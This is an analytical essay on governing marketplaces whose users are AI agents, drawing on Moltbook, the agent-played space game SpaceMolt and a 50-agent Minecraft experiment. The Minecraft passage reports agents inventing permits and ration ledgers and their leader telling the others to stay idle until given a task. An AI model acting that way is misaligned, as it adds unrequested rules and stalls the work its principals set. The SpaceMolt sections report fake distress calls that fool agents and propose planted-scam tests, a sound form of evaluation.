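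*Phantoms Crashers and Harassers* (2020), a paper on social spaces in virtual reality, argues that communities can govern themselves only with the right institutions, and uses LambdaMOO as an example. It also cites a prediction that online platforms will compete for users by offering different rules. Agents can switch marketplaces faster than people can, which should strengthen this competition, but a seller can't leave easily if it would lose its ratings. Letting sellers take their records with them would give users some power even in a marketplace without voting.

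Identities that are easy to create do the most harm to the conditions that depend on counting people. A marketplace can therefore adopt rules that suit its users, and leave small groups alone, before it knows who those users are, but it shouldn't hold binding elections until it knows.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, shows how quickly the count goes wrong. It has the same mix of agents, owners and an operator as an agent marketplace. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Schlicht and his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, built the first version in a few days. He said at the time that the agent largely ran the site, deleting spam and quietly restricting abusers, and that he often didn't know what it was doing.

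Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within five days. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that they had posted about 124,000 times, so at least 11 in 12 had never posted. It also found a lot of spam, organised manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, and no reliable way to tell whether a post came from an agent or a person. Roytburg (2026) called the site mostly "a hall of mirrors" in Fortune's *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*.

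Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) limited each account on the social network X to claiming one agent, according to an unofficial copy from January. But Knowledge Hub Media's *Meta Buys Moltbook* gives an estimate of 88 agents for every human user, which would mean about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents. Either people had many X accounts or the site counted agents that nobody had claimed. The security researcher Gal Nagli said that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, which would be a third of the site's accounts.

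Even with an honest count, a vote on Moltbook would not have been secure. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left a database open, exposing 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. Anyone who copied them could have posted or voted as somebody else's agent.

Meta announced on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price (DW, 2026). Moltbook's founders joined Meta's AI division. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Neither the agents nor their owners appear to have had any say in the sale.

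New terms after the sale also changed who was responsible for what agents did. The January terms had made agents responsible for their posts and owners for monitoring them. DigitalToday reports that the new terms gave agents no legal rights and made users fully responsible for their agents' actions, and that owners still had to sign up with an X account. Making users responsible is a better rule, because nobody can collect damages from an agent that owns nothing. But Moltbook can apply it only if it knows who the user is, and an X account doesn't prove that.

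The most recent measurements suggest that Moltbook is large, though much smaller than early claims. The October 2026 version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. That is about an eighth of the 1.5 million agents Moltbook once claimed. The count covers the whole study period, so fewer agents may be active now. A small share of agents produced much of the activity, as happens among people. But unlike on human sites, upvotes rose less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, so an operator shouldn't assume that agents' votes mean the same thing as people's votes.

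### Who gets a vote

One vote per agent is the worst option for a marketplace, because agents would vote far more reliably than people. If 8,000 people with one account each turned out at the 11% rate of EVE's first election, they would cast 880 votes, and a single company with 1,000 agents would outvote them.

The alternatives are to count verified principals, money deposited or money spent. Suppose a marketplace has 100 principals. One is a large company with 1,000 agents, a $30,000 deposit and $5,000 in recent purchases. Nine are sellers, each with 20 agents, a $1,000 deposit and $200 in purchases. The other 90 are small buyers, each with one agent, a $10 deposit and $40 in purchases.

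| Votes go to | Company | Nine sellers | 90 small buyers | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent | 79% | 14% | 7% | Anyone can make more agents |
| Each verified principal | 1% | 9% | 90% | People who risk little can outvote those who risk a lot |
| Each dollar deposited | 75% | 23% | 2% | The rich decide, and voters can borrow the money |
| Each dollar spent | 48% | 17% | 35% | Principals can pay themselves |

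When votes depend on wealth, an attacker can borrow enough money to win. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds and used it to gain a controlling share of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. The attacker passed a proposal that emptied the project's funds, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Requiring voters to deposit their money before anyone announces the proposal would prevent this attack, but the richest voters would still win.

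Counting purchases is even easier to cheat, through wash trading. Sending the same $100 between two wallets 100 times would add $10,000 in purchases, almost half of all spending in the example. The marketplace could ignore payments between wallets with the same owner, but it would have to identify the owners first.

Verified principals are the best basis for voting, because the other methods either favour the rich or need the same identity checks. The marketplace could weaken the main objection by requiring principals to make some purchases from unrelated sellers before they can vote, without giving big spenders extra votes. For changes that could bankrupt sellers, it could require separate majorities of buyers and sellers. Requiring both might cause deadlock, as LambdaMOO's two-to-one rule did, so the operator would need to keep emergency powers that expire after a few weeks unless voters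 renew them.

Verification doesn't guarantee independent votes, though. In *The Development of Political and Legal Systems in MMORPGs*, the elected leader of a guild recalls that his in-game wife also won a seat. Other members then accused him of being her puppet and said she controlled two votes.

Juries need verified principals too. If one person owns a third of all accounts and the marketplace picks 12 jurors from them at random, that person will control four jurors on average, and a majority on about one jury in 15. With verified principals, the same person would hold at most one seat. The marketplace should also choose jurors itself instead of taking volunteers, since volunteers may have an interest in the case.

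### Whether agents should have standing

A marketplace also has to decide whether an agent can bring a complaint or cast a vote in its own right. The case for letting only principals do so is that they own the money and answer for the losses. An agent's preferences come from its developer and its instructions, and its owner can change those preferences or make a thousand copies of the agent. If each copy could vote, the owner would have a thousand votes. Moltbook's new terms follow this view.

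There are also reasons to give agents some standing. No principal will spend an afternoon disputing a one-cent purchase, so small sellers could cheat freely if only humans could complain. The agent also has the best record of what the seller promised. Some philosophers argue that AI systems may come to have interests of their own, in which case a rule that recognised only owners could treat them unjustly. Such interests would be a reason to protect an agent from harm, but they wouldn't determine how many votes its copies should have.

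LambdaMOO separated the two roles fairly well. A character could bring a complaint in its court, but voters agreed in 1995 that punishments would apply to the person at the keyboard, across all of their characters. Mnookin proposed a similar division between LambdaMOO's court and real courts. A character harmed only inside LambdaMOO would have to use the court there, while a person who suffered real damage could sue.

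An agent marketplace could likewise let agents file complaints, submit evidence and accept small refunds, but leave votes, appeals and lawsuits to principals. Since an agent can file thousands of complaints a minute, the marketplace would need to limit each principal's open cases or charge a small fee, refunded if the complaint succeeds. Tomašev and colleagues point out that more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals for their users. These assistants would probably argue better in disputes too. The marketplace could offer every principal the same free agent for disputes, so that a small buyer wouldn't lose a case just because the seller could afford a better model.

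## A game economy whose players are AI agents

An operator can test rules like these with play money before real money is at stake. It can observe agents' trades, break the market on purpose, and reset the records afterwards without owing anyone compensation. The closest public example is probably SpaceMolt, an online space game that opened to AI agents in early 2026. Its developers made it for fun, not to test agent marketplaces, but it has already had bot fleets, self-trading and an attempted monopoly.

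SpaceMolt is a text game in which AI agents send commands for actions such as mining, travelling or selling. The server carries out one command per character every ten seconds. According to PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*, its creator, Ian Langworth, built the game with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and hasn't checked the code. The server program has grown to about 480,000 lines, and nobody on the team has read any of them, according to SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void*.

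Credits, the game's currency, have no real-money value, and Langworth ruled out cryptocurrency and paid advantages. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, the economy is intentional and nearly impermeable. Owners still pay for the computing their agents use, so running a large fleet costs real money without earning any.

### Order books and station managers

At first, agents could sell ore to a station at a fixed price or trade directly with another agent docked at the same place, but they almost never traded directly. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) describes how the developers gave every station an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, in February. The order book matches the best price first and, at equal prices, the oldest offer. If three agents each offer one unit of iron, at 8, 9 and 9 credits, an agent bidding 9 for two units buys the one at 8 and the older of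 the two at 9.

Each station also has a manager, a simple automated program rather than an AI agent. It starts with a million credits, buys what the station's factories need and sells what they make. Unlike the market maker in Prosperous Universe, it can't create the money it spends.

Managers base their prices on recent trades at their own station. If there are none, they use averages across the game, and if those are missing too, production costs. According to SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026), they update their orders about every five minutes, raising a bid by 3 percent when nobody fills it and lowering it by 2 percent when somebody does. Without a ceiling, an unfilled bid would double in about two hours.

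New miners still had trouble finding buyers, so the developers had one of their own agents, DriftMiner-7, offer to buy common ores at low prices at every major station. Within days, other buyers were paying enough that nobody sold to it.

### Counting credits and players

After the February figures, SpaceMolt's developers published more in *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) and *Month Two* (2026). The fourth column below shows credits per registered player.

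| Date | Credits | Registered players | Credits per player | Richest tenth's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 19 | 179.9 million | 2,304 | about 78,000 | about 90% |
| March 20 | over 700 million | over 3,400 | about 206,000 | 83% |
| April 13 | over 1.1 billion | over 4,735 | about 232,000 | 89% |

Credits per player tripled in under eight weeks, but that doesn't prove inflation, because prices also depend on how many goods agents sold and how quickly they spent their credits. Spending may have slowed. The developers' totals imply about 28,000 trades a day in the exchange's first six days and about 9,300 a day over the next month, though the early total may include station managers trading with themselves.

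The trend in credits per player also depends on whether one counts all registered players or only those online. About 700 agents were online at a typical moment in March, and 1,100 to 1,400 in April. Credits per online agent therefore stayed flat or fell, from about 1 million to between 790,000 and 1 million, while credits per registered player rose by 13 percent.

A price index would settle the question, but the developers didn't publish one for these dates. They called the economy inflationary in February, and in March they said inflation in the component market had swung by 231 points in six hours. In April the weapon market had a large correction because crafters had made too many weapons.

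The richest tenth's share could have risen without anyone getting richer, because the group grew from about 340 accounts in March to 474 in April. Many of the new accounts were bots with only their starting credits, so the top tenth probably expanded to include more than 100 established accounts that had been just below it. Those starting credits are also a faucet, since anyone can add currency to the economy by registering more characters.

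### Orders that nobody could fill

The first version of the station managers kept bidding for whatever the factories needed, even if nobody could make it. Within a day, 80 percent of every station's assets were in buy orders for goods such as quantum-stabilized alloy, which no player had ever produced. The stations then had nothing left to spend on the ore players were mining.

Ultima Online's shopkeepers also ran out of cash, but they had spent it on shirts nobody wanted. SpaceMolt's managers still owned their credits, which were tied up in unfilled orders, so the money supply looked normal and a conservation check would have balanced. Trade recovered within hours after the developers made managers halve any order that stayed unfilled for long enough and spend the freed credits on something else.

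Similar faults appeared later. SpaceMolt (2026) announced in July that stations had been bidding so little for supplies such as coolant that nobody sold them any. In October the developers again found excess money stuck in old orders, this time at the game's pirate bases. When one automated buyer fails, it makes sense to check the others for the same mistake.

### One owner with a hundred players

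A fleet of more than 100 bots called Kurarin mined and traded for days. Dozens of them then blew themselves up in coordinated waves so that their owner could collect the free ship modules that characters received when they came back after dying. When the developers patched this, the owner switched to killing his own alternate accounts to earn combat experience.

The patch removed one reward, but the owner still had 100 accounts and a reason to look for another reward. The combat reward needed a rule about ownership, such as giving no experience for killing a character that belongs to the same person.

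When Kurarin's owner stopped playing, recorded events in the game fell by 56 percent overnight. A marketplace that counted those bots as customers would have lost more than half its activity because one person left.

Another owner, Brocktree, told SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026) that he ran about 200 agents. Roughly 160 mined and 40 hauled cargo, and everything they collected passed through one character that never left its station. Gold farmers' trades form the same star shape, but in SpaceMolt it is an ordinary way to run a business. Brocktree made all the decisions himself because the AI agents he tried as planners couldn't manage so many ships. He also used ordinary scripts wherever he could because they cost less than a language model. The behaviour of those 200 agents is therefore better evidence of Brocktree's plans than of how AI agents choose to trade.

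Owners with several characters could also distort prices by trading between them. Suppose steel sells for 10 credits and an owner has one character sell a single plate to another for 100. The owner loses little, but a station that bases its bids on recent trades may offer more for the rest of the owner's steel. According to SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes*, a patch on October 23, 2026 stopped this by no longer treating trades between characters with the same owner as independent market prices. Such trades are still allowed. The developers didn't report whether anyone had used the trick.

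This is a good rule because it doesn't punish people for moving goods between their own characters. But it depends on knowing who owns each character, and a person with two logins could presumably still pass as two owners. An x402 marketplace would have even less information about ownership, because wallets don't include the owner's name.

The same day's patches also fixed a bug that let instant purchases go through when the buyer had no credits left. The x402 services that delivered several times for one payment had a similar problem. If the sellers in SpaceMolt were still paid, the bug also created credits.

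### A copper monopoly and fake distress calls

By March, a faction called NZOA had stockpiled more than 17,000 units of copper to try to monopolise it. The faction's leader went offline for 25 days, a deputy couldn't keep the operation running, and the monopoly collapsed. The developers blamed the leader's absence, but the plan was probably weak anyway, because NZOA apparently owned only a stockpile and other players could keep mining. EVE's technetium cartel, by contrast, owned the moons that produced its mineral.

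One agent got a real monopoly by controlling the source of dark matter. It was the first to build a dark matter extractor, which required rare materials from five empires, and it became the third-richest player in the game.

The developers used CCP's remedy on another expensive good, energy crystals. They increased the ore supply and added other ways to make some of the related goods. Prices fell, though the developers still thought they were too high.

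Agents were more cooperative when others ran out of fuel. The developers first let stranded players offer a reward for rescue, but rescuers often arrived without a fuel pump, dropped some fuel cells and left without collecting the reward. A simpler system that sent nearby players a mission worked better. One faction numbered its rescue requests and had passed 1,500 by March.

The developers then programmed the game's pirates to fake distress calls using the name of a real player the pirates had recently seen in the area. They wrote that rescuers "still fall for it every time", but did not report a failure rate. One likely reason is that many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. Some rescues were also automated.

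Since April, players have had to wait an hour between distress calls, and the calls have reached only pilots within five jumps, according to SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes*. These limits reduce unnecessary calls but don't help a rescuer recognise a fake. It would be better for the server to confirm that the named player sent the call. Agents in a marketplace need the same check when a message asks them to send money to a familiar partner at a new address.

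### Wars, freight and the developers' own traders

In August 2026, a player called AetherWraith wrecked a station belonging to Ironlight Combine, an industrial faction. Ironlight put 196.6 million credits into its response over the next 23 hours, about 16 times its recent rate, according to SpaceMolt's *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved* (2026). The average price of steel plate more than doubled.

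The developers then excluded Ironlight's purchases and found that the price of steel had barely changed for everyone else. Ironlight had bought all the cheap steel and moved on to the expensive offers. Across 126 actively traded items, prices for other buyers were generally flat or lower, although the price of aluminium ore had more than doubled even for them. Excluding a large buyer's purchases is a useful way to separate its effect on prices from general inflation, and any marketplace with reliable records of owners could do the same.

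Ironlight's largest expense was 90 million credits for licences to build warships. The fee went to a treasury that funds stations' purchases, so it was not a true sink. Some of it probably began returning to players within a day.

One of SpaceMolt's own developers runs both Ironlight and DriftMiner-7, partly to find bugs, according to *Behind the Scenes* (cahaseler, 2026). The August account of the war didn't mention this. The omission does little harm while credits are worthless, but a real marketplace should disclose which trading agents its staff run.

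In November the developers tightened the rules for hauling other players' cargo. According to SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes*, a new carrier can hold two contracts at once. As its record improves, it moves up through tiers that allow four, eight and then unlimited contracts. A carrier that breaks a contract drops a tier and needs ten more on-time deliveries to regain it. A carrier that fails three times within 24 hours can't take new contracts for 12 hours. Shippers can also refuse carriers with recent failures.

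A carrier that opens a package it failed to deliver, while the shipper still has a claim to it, owes the shipper the package's appraised value. This avoids the inflated-collateral scam in EVE's delivery contracts, because the shipper doesn't set the value. But the appraisal relies on market prices where they exist, so an owner who could still fake those prices could inflate the debt. The starting limit of two contracts applies to each carrier separately, so someone with 100 characters could take 200 contracts.

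### How reliable the SpaceMolt record is

Nearly everything known about SpaceMolt's economy comes from its developers, who wrote the March and April posts with Claude Opus 4.6. They took the main statistics from the game's records but said they couldn't verify every story about individual players. The players' own reports are a poor check, because many of the bugs they report don't exist.

Some of the figures also conflict. In March the developers gave the launch date as February 6, but on February 19 they had written that the game was twenty days old, which would mean it launched on January 30. They counted 1,076 direct trades between players by March, but in April they described three such trades in a month as a start. To get their February figure of 23 open orders per "active player", they divided by everyone who had ever registered.

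The wealth figures may not be comparable with later ones either. Until July, the wealth ranking left out items in sell orders, so a player's rank fell when they put goods up for sale, according to SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes*. Placing or cancelling an order also changed a player's recorded earnings and spending.

None of this suggests dishonesty, and even CCP published a chart that got EVE's money supply wrong. SpaceMolt has since published a dataset about its economy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Outsiders may be able to use it to check the totals, but they would have to allow for constant rule changes, since the developers had made 1,929 releases by November 29, more than six a day.

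### Fifty agents in Minecraft

A shorter experiment put agents in a world without a market. The startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents, gave 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours in the building game Minecraft and told them to "build a thriving civilization" (Y Combinator, *Agents in Games*, 2026).

In 90 seconds, the agents cut down almost every tree within reach. An agent named Ada became leader, apparently because her name came first in the directory. Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths happened on the first night. Agents that died lost only what they were carrying, but the group became steadily more cautious, and Ada eventually told the others to stay idle in shelters until somebody gave them a task.

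They also created permits and a ration ledger. A hungry agent had to ask another, Ines, for permission to take a fish from a chest. 林 (2026) reports in *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境* that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing one of them to handle a little fertiliser for a single wheat field. The researchers call this a "coordination trap", in which capable agents spend so much effort dividing up the work that the group gets little done.

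A smaller team did much better. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe four agents that defeated the game's final boss in just over 27 hours, despite dying 605 times. The agents sent about two chat messages each per hour, compared with about 39 each in the group of 50. But they used a different model and had a much clearer goal, so team size may not explain the difference.

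SpaceMolt's exchange suggests another way out of the trap. A station that needs ore raises its bid, and miners can respond without asking permission. Price competition can also be dangerous, as when it bankrupted firms in Agent Bazaar. Still, the Minecraft experiment is worth repeating with a simple food market to see whether fewer agents go hungry.

Google DeepMind may eventually provide better evidence from EVE Online. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) announced work with game developers on prototypes of new ways to play. DeepMind's earlier work on Atari, Go and StarCraft tested how well AI could play, not how it would affect a market. There don't seem to be any published results yet on AI agents trading in EVE's economy. An experiment in a separate copy of EVE would be especially useful because CCP's monthly reports show how the same market behaves with human players.

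### What to measure before real money enters

An operator planning a rehearsal should decide in advance which results would delay the opening. SpaceMolt's experience suggests these measurements:

| Measure | What it would catch |
| --- | --- |
| Every faucet and sink, compared with all balances each hour | Purchases that create credits |
| Activity and wealth by owner as well as by agent | A market that depends on one fleet |
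| Prices for a fixed set of goods, without same-owner trades or the largest buyer | Self-trading, and shortages mistaken for inflation |
| Share of money in orders older than a day | Buyers bidding for things nobody can supply |
| Share of planted scams that agents fall for | Fake requests for help or payment |
| Completed work per message sent | Agents stuck in meetings |
| Time from a planted bug to a complete trading halt | Alarms and switches that don't work |

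Charts of individual automated traders are useful too. Michi judged the damage in Prosperous Universe by comparing the market maker's balances with the total money supply, which showed how much of the new currency had stayed in the game.

An operator who tests agents with planted scams needs many trials to estimate how often the agents fall for them. If agents resist 300 different attempts, the operator can be fairly confident that the failure rate for similar scams is below about 1 percent. Repeating one message 300 times would show much less, because copies of the same model tend to react in the same way. The operator should rerun the tests whenever many agents switch to a new model.

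A rehearsal with play money can't show how hard people will try to steal real money. Kurarin's owner worked hard to win worthless equipment, but professional thieves had no reason to join. The operator can attract people with some of the same skills by paying outsiders for every exploit they find. The prize should be at least as much as a thief could take before an automatic halt. If that is $1,000 on the first day, a $50 prize will mostly attract people who wouldn't have stolen the money anyway.
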